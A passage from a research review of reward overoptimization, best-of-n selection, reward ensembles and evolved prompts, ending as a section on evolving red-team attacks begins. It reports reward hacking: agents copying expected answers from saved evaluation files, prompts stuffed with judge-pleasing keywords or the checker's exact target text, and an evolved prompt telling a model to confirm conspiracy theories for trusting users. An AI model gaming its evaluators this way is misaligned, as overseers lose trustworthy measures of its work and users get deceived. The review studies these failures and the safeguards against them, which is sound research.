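Their more direct evidence comes from tasks that were not part of the training. Averaged over five such tasks, Pass@32 rose under ES and fell under GRPO for all three models trained on GSM8K. But Qwen2.5-7B's average Pass@1 on the same tasks fell from 53.8% to 53.3% with ES and rose to 54.7% with GRPO. The half-point loss is much smaller than the decline on HellaSwag, but GRPO preserved the model's abilities better on this measure.

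Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier finding to overfitting. Whatever the training method, a model that goes over the same 200 puzzles for hundreds of iterations may become specialized to them at the expense of everything else. That would explain why HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off. But a model trained with GRPO on the same number of examples did not forget, so overfitting would have to affect ES more strongly. Besides the amount of data, the two studies differ in their training task and their tests of older abilities. A cleaner experiment would fix the task and the number of updates, vary only the number of training examples, and track the same older abilities throughout. Abdi and colleagues note that they tracked only one such ability, and Ba and colleagues warn that ES may preserve abilities unevenly across tasks and repeated updates. To show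 whether ES preserves guardrails, an experiment would also have to test whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

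## Choosing outputs with one or several reward models

Best-of-n sampling is a single generation of selection, with n answers to one prompt as the population and a reward model as the evaluator. It does not change the model's weights, so it cannot make the model forget anything, and an exploit that is selected once is no more likely to appear again unless developers train the model on the selected answers. Raising n is enough to increase the selection pressure, so best-of-n is a convenient way to measure what happens when a search optimizes harder against a flawed evaluator.

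### Drift and rare exploits

The KL divergence between the answers best-of-n returns and the ones the model would give unaided has a simple upper bound:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le \ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

To derive the right-hand side, let an answer's rank be the fraction of the model's possible answers that score lower. A single answer is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring of the $n$ answers ranks below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so its rank has density $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the distribution of the highest-scoring answer's rank gives $\ln n-(n-1)/n$.

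This formula is an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most return the better output every time, which gives a divergence of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is close to exact when the model rarely gives the same answer twice, which is usual for long texts. Beirami and colleagues also show that the winner outscores a fresh answer from the same model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, a limit that is already 94% at $n=16$.

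Now suppose the model produces a certain exploit with probability $p$ per answer, and the reward model scores it above everything else. Best-of-n returns the exploit whenever it turns up among the candidates, which happens with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.001$:

| n | KL bound (nats) | Chance of returning the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% |

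Between n = 16 and n = 1,000, the KL bound roughly triples, but the exploit becomes forty times as likely. A modest KL figure is therefore weak evidence that rare failures are unlikely. The probability of an exploit follows the Pass@K formula, with an exploit in place of a correct answer. A larger sample is as likely to include a rare bad answer as an equally rare good one, and only the reward model separates them.

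### More candidates, worse answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the point at which extra search starts to do harm. Human ratings of so many answers would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

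$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where the second formula is for reinforcement learning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy. The best-of-n curve rises at first, peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

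Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how hard different methods optimize. The same caution applies to ES's lower KL in the length experiment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model.

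Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then true quality rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score. For true quality to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse at the extremes. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and selection then favours answers far longer than any in that data. The experiment can't detect mistakes that human judges would also make, because the gold model defines what counts as good.

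The same rise and fall appears in newer models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on benchmarks whose answers a program can check. They also tested a penalty for unusual answers. A small network is trained to predict the reward model's internal activations on the language model's ordinary answers. Its predictions are worse for answers unlike those, so the method subtracts the prediction error from the reward. The table shows accuracy in percent.

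| Benchmark | Selection by | Best at any n | At n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | reward | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| | reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| | penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | reward | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| | reward minus penalty | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| | penalty alone | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | reward | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| | reward minus penalty | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| | penalty alone | 22.9 | 22.1 |

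On GSM8K, whose training questions supplied the ordinary answers, the combination worked best and largely prevented the decline. On the other two benchmarks, picking the most typical answer without the reward model worked better than any method that used its scores. But the penalty also counts against answers that are unusual because they are exceptionally good, and finding such answers is a main reason to search widely.

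### What a correlated score can guarantee

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how well its scores agree with human judgments on ordinary outputs. *Correlated Proxies* turned this into a formal condition, that the proxy and the true reward have correlation $r$ on the outputs of a reference model. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that satisfies the condition and optimize for the worst of them. Measured in standard deviations, the gain in true reward over the reference model is at least

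$$r\,G-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-G^2},$$

where $G$ is the average gain in proxy reward. The term $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of drift that gives much more weight than KL does to large increases in rare outputs.

Best-of-n fits this framework neatly, because every answer it returns is one the reference model could have given. If ties are negligible, its chi-squared divergence is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, which grows roughly in proportion to n, while the KL bound grows only with its logarithm. With normally distributed proxy scores and a correlation of 0.8, the guarantee works out as follows, in standard deviations:

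| n | Average proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 2.07 | −0.33 |

The proxy score keeps rising with n, but the guarantee peaks at around n = 4 or 5 and is negative by n = 32. This is a worst case, and most reward models will do better. But even a respectable correlation of 0.8 on ordinary outputs does not by itself rule out that best-of-32 makes answers worse. Liu and colleagues used their objective to train agents in five simulated environments, and it gave better worst-case returns than the earlier method from *Correlated Proxies*. They did not apply it to best-of-n.

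### A population of evaluators

A reward ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. It is a population of evaluators, though developers usually train the members by gradient descent and don't evolve them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$:

- the mean of the scores
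- the minimum, so that an answer is only as good as its harshest score
- the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance, which penalizes disagreement

An invented example with five reward models and $\lambda=0.5$ shows how the rules differ.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good | 6, 7, 6, 7, 6 | 6.4 | 6 | 6.3 |
| B, bad but fools one model | 4, 4, 4, 4, 19 | 7.0 | 4 | −11.0 |
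| C, bad but fools all five | 9, 9, 10, 9, 9 | 9.2 | 9 | 9.1 |

The mean ranks B above A because one large error outweighs four sound scores. The other two rules avoid this mistake, and all three choose C.

Coste and colleagues used Gao's design with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds, and in some runs flipped a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold score above that of a single reward model by up to about 30% when labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. Using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing disagreement never led to overoptimization in these tests, but using the mean did when the labels were noisy.

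In reinforcement learning, these two conservative rules still needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Going from four reward models to five made little difference.

### Errors the evaluators share

An ensemble of reward models helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of five models has a 30% chance of overrating a bad answer. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five overrate it is $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. If they share all their errors, the probability is 30%, no better than with one model. If a third of each model's errors are common to all five and the rest are independent, the probability is about 10%. Adding more models would barely lower that figure, because almost all of it comes from the shared errors.

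Searching over more answers makes it more likely that one will fool every model in the ensemble. Among 16 bad answers, the chance that at least one does so is 4% if the models' errors are independent and 82% if a third of the errors are shared. Among 1,000 bad answers, the chance is 91% even with independent errors.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models differ. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on every task. The resulting 25 reward models per size scored similarly on ordinary test data. In summarizing Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

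Ensembles worked better when their reward models came from separate pretraining runs. In best-of-n on the summarization task, a larger T5 judge rated the selected summary above one from the starting model 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection. The rate rose to 87.3% with five reward models that shared a pretraining run and to 90% with five from separate runs. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles and could have shared their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used a separate PaLM 2 model as a judge, and ensembles again did better than single models.

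Even pretraining the reward models separately did not prevent some exploits. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of an assistant's answers were in list form, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors. The same trends appeared when the researchers trained against the members one at a time, so there was little disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers in their training data, but that their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from it.

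These failures came from reinforcement learning, which moved the model much further than best-of-n did. But selection can amplify a habit the model already has without moving it far. If a model uses lists in 8% of its answers and lists always score highest, best-of-16 will return a list about 74% of the time, because that is how often a batch of 16 contains at least one.

The contrast with Coste's more encouraging results is probably related to the source of the labels. Coste and colleagues used labels from a gold model and added random mistakes, and such mistakes tend to cancel when several models are combined. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for the list and length results. Human raters may consistently favour a feature such as length, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn the same preference.

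Random label errors may also lead to shared mistakes. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping 10% of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a routine check would probably miss. As the share of swapped labels rose from zero to half, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward grew from 0.16 to 0.39. If reward models rely on length whenever their labels are uninformative, every member of an ensemble trained on poor data could have the same bias.

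### Averaging the evaluators' weights

An ensemble of M reward models takes M times the memory and computation of one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by averaging the models' weights instead of their scores:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

The result is a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. Averaging works here because all M models start from the same pretrained network and stay close to it, so weights between theirs also produce good reward models. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. The researchers make the models differ by changing the data order, the training settings and the checkpoint each one starts from.

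In reinforcement learning on a summarization task, a model trained with a weight-averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. True quality, as measured by a separate control reward, still fell eventually, but averaging more models delayed this. Ramé and colleagues also found that weight averaging handles wrong labels better than score averaging. Each training run memorizes the wrong labels differently, and averaging the weights weakens what the runs don't share.

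Weight averaging also offers little protection against shared errors, because a bias learned in every run survives the averaging. The method requires shared pretraining, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues got their best results from models pretrained separately. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied biases that enter the preference data because a model's better answers happen to carry them. They found that specialized reward models, including WARM, could not fix the problem without lowering answer quality. Developers can also revise their evaluators during the search, although Wang and colleagues warn that the evaluator and the model may then converge on the same blind spots.

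### Rewards for different things

The reward models in an ensemble all estimate the same quality. Developers also combine rewards for different qualities, such as correctness and brevity, and the sum can favor a worse output even when each reward is accurate. Suppose a careful solution is long and correct 60% of the time, while a bare guess is always short and almost never correct. If correctness and brevity are worth one point each, the guess scores higher, averaging about 1 point to the careful solution's 0.6.

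Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, using a simplified model of GRPO training with two rewards, one harder to earn than the other. They prove that if the scoring rule treats the rewards alike and gives credit for earning just one, training converges on the behaviour that earns the easier reward, whatever the model did at the start. Their experiments showed the same pattern. A model trained on the sum of correctness and brevity rewards gave a wrong answer eight tokens long when asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. Models trained to write programs with an added reward for speed wrote programs that exited immediately. Giving the easier reward less weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed at another.

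Li and colleagues address this by giving credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. For Qwen3-4B, Pass@4 was 58.1% with this rule and 22.0% with the plain sum. Answers were also 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. To decide which reward should come first, they train the model briefly on each reward separately and choose the one that changes it least. This method chose correctness in every setting they tested.

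Best-of-n has a similar problem, although it involves no training. Under the plain sum, a long correct answer and a short wrong one tie at 1. Taking the minimum, which protects an ensemble from a single faulty member, also ties them, at 0. Giving credit for brevity only to correct answers ranks the correct one higher, provided the correctness check is sound. If the check has a loophole, a short wrong answer that exploits it earns both rewards.

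## Evolving prompts against a judge

Prompt evolution changes a model's instructions but not its weights. An instruction that exploits a flaw in the judge model affects every later answer, whereas an exploit found by best-of-n affects only the answer to one question. But people can read a prompt, edit it or go back to an earlier version, which they can't easily do with billions of weights.

### From scores to written feedback

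In prompt evolution, the population is a set of written instructions. An instruction's fitness is the score a fixed model gets on sample tasks when following it. A language model creates new candidates by rewriting one instruction or combining two.

EvoPrompt, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2023, follows the classic evolutionary pattern. It picks two parent prompts, favouring those with high scores, and a language model combines them and then alters the result. Promptbreeder, from the same year, also evolves the instructions for mutating prompts, so the search can improve how it generates new ones. Both methods select prompts by score, which doesn't show why a prompt failed.

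*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model that explanation. It runs a prompt on a few tasks and records the model's reasoning, tool use and any comments from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error message. A language model reads this record and rewrites the prompt. If the new version scores higher on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool. At the end it returns the prompt with the best average score. Written feedback makes each trial more informative, but it can also show the editing model how the evaluator awards points, which would help it find exploits as well as improvements.

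### Keeping prompts that win on different tasks

GEPA chooses parents by their results on individual tasks. In this invented example, three prompts each attempt four validation tasks:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

A greedy search would always mutate A. GEPA drops C, because A does at least as well as C on every task and better on one. It keeps B, the only prompt that solves task 4. A has the top score on three tasks and B on two, so GEPA picks A as the next parent with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. B may contain a useful rule that no descendant of A would contain.

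Agrawal and colleagues tested this choice on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, keeping the rest of the method the same. The average score was 48.8 before optimization. It rose to 54.9 when the search built new prompts only from the best one, to 54.0 when it built them from the best four, and to 61.3 with GEPA's rule. The greedy search found one good change early and then used the rest of its budget trying to refine it.

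The rule can preserve a prompt because of an error in the evaluator. If the answer key for task 4 is wrong, B may survive only because it gives the same wrong answer. A greedy search would have discarded B for its low average, but GEPA would keep using it as a parent.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per benchmark, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. The table shows test scores.

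| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

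GEPA's average was about six points higher than GRPO's, but most of that lead came from HotpotQA and HoVer. Both tasks involve searching for a second document after reading the first, and a few sentences can explain how to do that well. GEPA's prompt for HotpotQA (from a run with GPT-4.1 Mini) includes an instruction to look for what the first search missed instead of rephrasing the question. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, where better instructions may help less than training. GRPO also gained only one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 attempts, so a better-tuned version might have narrowed the gap.

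### How much of the gain comes from evolution

A much simpler search can match GEPA's average score. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, built a control that shows a language model a few random examples, asks it to write a prompt, scores the prompt and keeps it if it beats the best so far. This is best-of-n applied to prompts, with each prompt written without using earlier prompts or feedback. On the same six benchmarks with GPT-4.1-mini, both methods averaged 61.14. The control used 55% fewer attempts and cost an average of $7.70 per benchmark, compared with $11.34 for GEPA.

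Although GEPA and the control tied on average, GEPA led by 6.0 points on HotpotQA and 4.7 on LiveBench-Math, while the control led by 5.0 on HoVer and 4.0 on PUPA. On HoVer, the control needed about as many attempts as GEPA, because a smaller budget had given a weak result. These are single runs, so small differences mean little.

Chen also found that validation scores can be badly inflated. On IFBench, the control's winning prompt scored 96.7% on the validation examples and 51.5% on the test. The budget works out to 20 prompts, each tested on 30 examples. If all 20 were equally good and each example was simply right or wrong, picking the top scorer would inflate the score by about 17 points. The gap was 45 points, so the validation examples were probably also easier than the test examples or of a different kind. On LiveBench-Math, searching longer raised the validation score but lowered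 the test score.

Other evolved prompts raised scores partly by adapting to how the test was graded. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 5.6 points. Some of the new rules in the prompt covered answer format, such as giving exact values instead of decimals, which turned near-misses into exact matches. These rules are useful if users want that format, but they don't make the model better at mathematics.

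*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which GEPA expanded an agent's prompt from 5 lines to 195. The additions included lessons for named benchmark tasks, and one listed the exact text that the checking program looks for in the output.

*P^2O* (2026), which combines GEPA with reinforcement learning, argues that its evolved prompts contain real strategies. The editing model saw fewer than 300 of the problems, under 15% of the difficult ones, and the method used separate problems to select prompts. The combined method beat GRPO by 21.5 points on AIME 2024, a gain too large for memorized answers to explain. This is good evidence against leaked answers, but it doesn't rule out a general trick for getting past the checker, since that would also work on unseen problems.

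### Evolving rules of conduct

Researchers have also evolved prompts for alignment goals, with mixed results. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to try to make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions as often as people do. A response scored 1 if it matched a human's response to the same prompt on whether to endorse the action, and 0 otherwise. After about 8,000 evaluations, GEPA had found no instruction that beat the original.

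Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, had more success with written principles for groups of agents. In their simulation, six language-model agents in two teams gather resources for building projects. Every ten turns, the agent that has delivered the least is eliminated, so sabotaging a rival can pay. The fitness of a set of rules is

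$$S=\max(0,\;0.5P+0.3V-0.2C),$$

where $P$ is progress on the projects, $V$ is the fraction of agents that survive and $C$ is the frequency of aggressive acts. The search ran for 30 iterations with three populations that exchanged their best rules.

| Rules | Progress | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete and sabotage | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| "Helpful, harmless, honest" | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
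| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The evolved rules are concrete. For example, one requires agents to deliver any resources they are carrying before doing anything else. The agents also nearly stopped talking to one another. But the game removes four of the six agents whatever they do, so survival could not exceed 33%. The "helpful, harmless, honest" rules had already eliminated conflict, and the evolved rules improved on them only through greater progress on the projects. This is evidence that evolution can find efficient rules for one game, but it is little evidence about whether evolved principles would make agents behave better when good conduct and productivity conflict.

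Noisy scores are also a problem, because each candidate played only two games during the search. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026), which evolves rules for two competing groups, describes a case where noisy fitness estimates led the mutating model to stop following its stated objective.

### Failures in production

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives the most detailed account of prompt optimization going wrong, based on several months of running it in production. Wahi used ten test suites of 9 to 100 cases, nine for reviewing contracts and compliance documents and one for rating code quality. In each loop, a language model rewrote a prompt and the software kept versions that scored better.

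In one compliance suite, a judge checked whether the system's reasons for flagging a clause matched a human reviewer's, but it gave heavy weight to certain keywords. A mutation made the system begin every explanation with boilerplate full of those keywords. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding defects did not change. Nothing in the earlier edits had pointed the optimizer toward the keywords, and using them broke no rule.

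In other early runs, agents had access to files, and their workspace contained saved results from previous evaluations. An agent would list the directory, open the results and copy the expected answer to its current case. On a suite of 47 contract cases, these runs scored 100%. With the saved files deleted and file access removed, the same system scored 68.1%. On five other suites, the system also scored 100% with the exploit, but between 35.3% and 88.9% without it.

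The copying came to light because one of the 47 cases had a mistaken answer key that listed a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. The exploiting runs gave that same answer, which no honest analysis would produce.

Wahi also tried to improve a judge by optimizing its prompt. The judge rated code on a five-point scale and matched the reference score exactly on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. The full set includes those 15, so if the judge rated them the same way both times, it matched on only about 41% of the other 39. Senior engineers had scored the 15, while a model calibrated to their scores had labelled the other 39, so some of the drop may come from the labels rather than overfitting.

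Over four rounds of rewriting the scoring rubric, agreement fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Having the judge write its reasons before its score, with the same rubric, raised agreement to 51.9%. Originally, the judge gave its score first and then justified it. The gain is five more directories out of 54 in a single run, so the test needs repeating, ideally with another family of models.

Errors outside the judge did as much damage:

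- A mutation replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers no longer had the expected format, so the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. This happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the software promoted the empty rubric.
- A data-processing bug marked some illegal contract clauses as acceptable. An agent that correctly flagged missing tax clauses then lost points, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from its prompt.
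- A mutation changed the output from a single object to a list. The answers were correct, but the scoring script crashed on them.

In the tax case, the optimizer used a misleading result from a bad label to remove a correct rule from the system. This is worse than a single evaluation with the same label, which would have given only one wrong score.

### Separating proposals from decisions

Wahi's response is a system called PROCTOR, in which no model can both propose a change and apply it. An edit goes through these steps:

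1. A critic model diagnoses failures on the training cases.
2. An optimizer model drafts a small edit. It has no tools and cannot see the scoring software.
3. Ordinary code rejects the edit if it makes too many changes, adds too many examples, tells the agent to open files or run commands, or breaks the output format.
4. A "teacher" model judges whether the edit expresses a general rule or memorizes a case. Its approval cannot override a rejection by the code.
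5. A coordinating agent applies the edit, reruns the tests and restores the old prompt if the pass rate drops.

The tested agents also run without access to saved results. If a suite has at least 20 cases, PROCTOR hides some of them from the models that propose and review edits. Each suite can include a "canary", a deliberately impossible case modelled on the accidental one, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

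Wahi counts thirteen rejections or reversals over roughly fifty rounds. Six were edits that the teacher had approved but that made the system worse, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the tests caught these six, which reading the text had missed. The count of thirteen somewhat overstates what the automatic checks caught, because it includes the placeholder rubric, which Wahi elsewhere says only a human audit caught.

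The largest suite provides the best evidence that an improvement was real. One optimization run on it raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Most other held-out sets had four to eight cases, too few to detect anything except a very large drop in the pass rate.

PROCTOR still depends on a language model to judge whether an edit generalizes. The optimizer gets up to three attempts and retains the teacher's objections, so it may learn to get the teacher's approval instead of fixing the problem. A canary can also miss an agent that copies only some answers. The evidence comes from one author's private deployment, with one family of models, mostly single runs and no comparison with the loop without safeguards. It shows that these failures happen, but not how common they are or how much each safeguard helps.

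The problem may be wider. *PrefPO*, which introduces a prompt optimizer based on pairwise comparisons, reports that its own method gamed the evaluation criteria in 37% of cases and that TextGrad, an existing method, did so in 86%.

### Why distance does not rank the methods

It is tempting to assume that methods that move a model further are more prone to reward hacking, which would make prompt optimization safer than training. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares changes to weights, selection among outputs and changes to prompts, and argues that distance alone cannot rank them. Low drift does limit the damage. If the evaluator's errors span a range of width $M$, then a change with KL divergence $d$ from the original model can raise the average undeserved score by at most

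$$M\sqrt{d/2}.$$

But this is an upper limit, and a method that moves further may stay well below it. In Wahi's counterexample, a model has three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and the evaluator mistakenly gives the second a score of 1.

| Version | Output probabilities | KL divergence (nats) | Average undeserved score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Large change | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
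| Small change | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The formula allows the undeserved score to rise by up to 0.37 for the large change and 0.08 for the small one. The large change actually lowers it by 0.18, because it moves away from the evaluator's error, while the small change raises it by 0.07. The effect depends on whether the method moves toward the evaluator's mistakes.

If one method can produce every behaviour another can, its worst case must be at least as bad, so the two can be ranked by worst case. But nobody has shown that this condition holds in general for real prompts and training methods, and a search may never find the worst behaviour it could produce.

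A second calculation by Wahi, with five possible outputs, shows that the ranking of methods can depend on which outputs the evaluator overrates. The original model's average true reward is 0.31. When the evaluator overrates rare bad outputs, best-of-n eventually lowers the true reward toward 0.10, while a restricted change meant to resemble prompting raises it to 0.60. When the evaluator instead overrates a common bad output, the same restricted method lowers the true reward to 0.04. Restricting the search gave no protection in that case because the exploit was already close to the model's normal behaviour. The calculations are exact, but they use invented numbers and no real prompts.

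### Readable prompts can still surprise

Capping a prompt's length or the number of edits doesn't limit KL divergence, because one sentence can change almost every answer while a long addition may change nothing. Developers can easily read the prompt, but they have to run the model to learn its effect.

Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025. The resulting prompt kept the normal instructions and added facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. A reviewer might have thought this trivia pointless but would have been unlikely to predict its effect. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, and the model began ending most responses with the literal placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

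The position of an instruction can matter too. Four test cases were timing out, so Wahi added a rule telling agents not to call file tools when none were available. The rule fixed two of the cases when it was at the end of the relevant section, below an emphatic order to read a file. Nearly the same rule fixed all four when it was moved above that order and labelled as taking priority.

Evolved prompts still have the advantage of being readable. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll deliberately gave GEPA rewards that it could exploit. One reward favoured agreeing with the false beliefs of users who had trusted AI advice in the past. The evolved prompt contained explicit instructions to confirm conspiracy theories for trusting users and debunk them for sceptical ones. Across three such tasks, prompts that caused frequent reward hacking usually described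 it. Models trained by reinforcement learning to hack at similar rates mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning.

Deleting the passages about hacking from a prompt reduced hacking and generally kept the legitimate improvements. But the language model that deleted them sometimes left fragments that did not describe the hack yet still caused some of it. A prompt may also omit an exploit that the model already uses without being told to. In two of the three tasks, reinforcement learning earned more reward than any evolved prompt, so it may have found strategies that the prompts did not express.

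### Evolution and training as loophole finders

A direct comparison would give each method the same exploitable rules and count the loopholes it finds. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) did this with 72 simulated sets of social rules, such as airline ticketing and drug patents. Thirty-two are real regulations without the amendments that later closed their loopholes. Twenty have planted loopholes, and another twenty retell those in fictional worlds. The model proposes a plan and earns points for its simulated outcome, without being asked to find a loophole.

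The evolutionary baseline adapts EvoPrompt to evolve plans instead of prompts. A language model combines and mutates two parent plans, and the highest-scoring plans survive. Every method was allowed to generate the same number of plans, 60 per environment for reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of known loopholes each method found.

| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Fictional versions |
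|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in real rules, but EvoPrompt matched it on planted loopholes and beat it on the fictional ones. EvoPrompt did no better than best-of-n on real rules, so combining and mutating plans did not increase the number of loopholes found there. Liu and colleagues suggest that real regulations contain several loopholes and so favor a search that keeps adapting as each one is closed, whereas the planted sets concentrate on a single weakness. The real loopholes are also public knowledge, so training may have partly drawn out what the model had already read.

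The plans also differed in quality. On real rules, 91% of the plans from reinforcement learning matched a known loophole, compared with 79% for EvoPrompt. A judge model rated EvoPrompt's plans as more harmful if carried out (2.9 against 1.9 on a four-point scale) but less feasible (1.9 against 2.8). Liu and colleagues think many of EvoPrompt's plans relied on invented details. The loopholes that reinforcement learning found also survived longer when the rules were tightened repeatedly.

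The paper's most prominent number, a 25-fold higher score for reinforcement learning, compares it with repeated prompting in one social-media environment, so it does not measure the gap between training and evolution. Another test does favour training. Models trained on the real rules scored more than 15 points higher on the planted and fictional sets than models trained directly on those sets, which would also put them ahead of EvoPrompt. However, that figure is for the best checkpoint from training on the real rules, and choosing the best of several checkpoints tends to inflate the result.

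## Evolving attacks to find a model's failures

In red-teaming, the search looks for prompts that make the *target*, the model under test, fail. A judge model usually scores how harmful the target's response to each prompt is. Developers want to learn about many different weaknesses before attackers do, but a search for the most harmful response tends to find the same weakness repeatedly. Quality-diversity search finds more varied attacks, but it is easy to draw too strong a conclusion from a collection that holds one attack of every kind.

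### Why one score leads to one kind of attack

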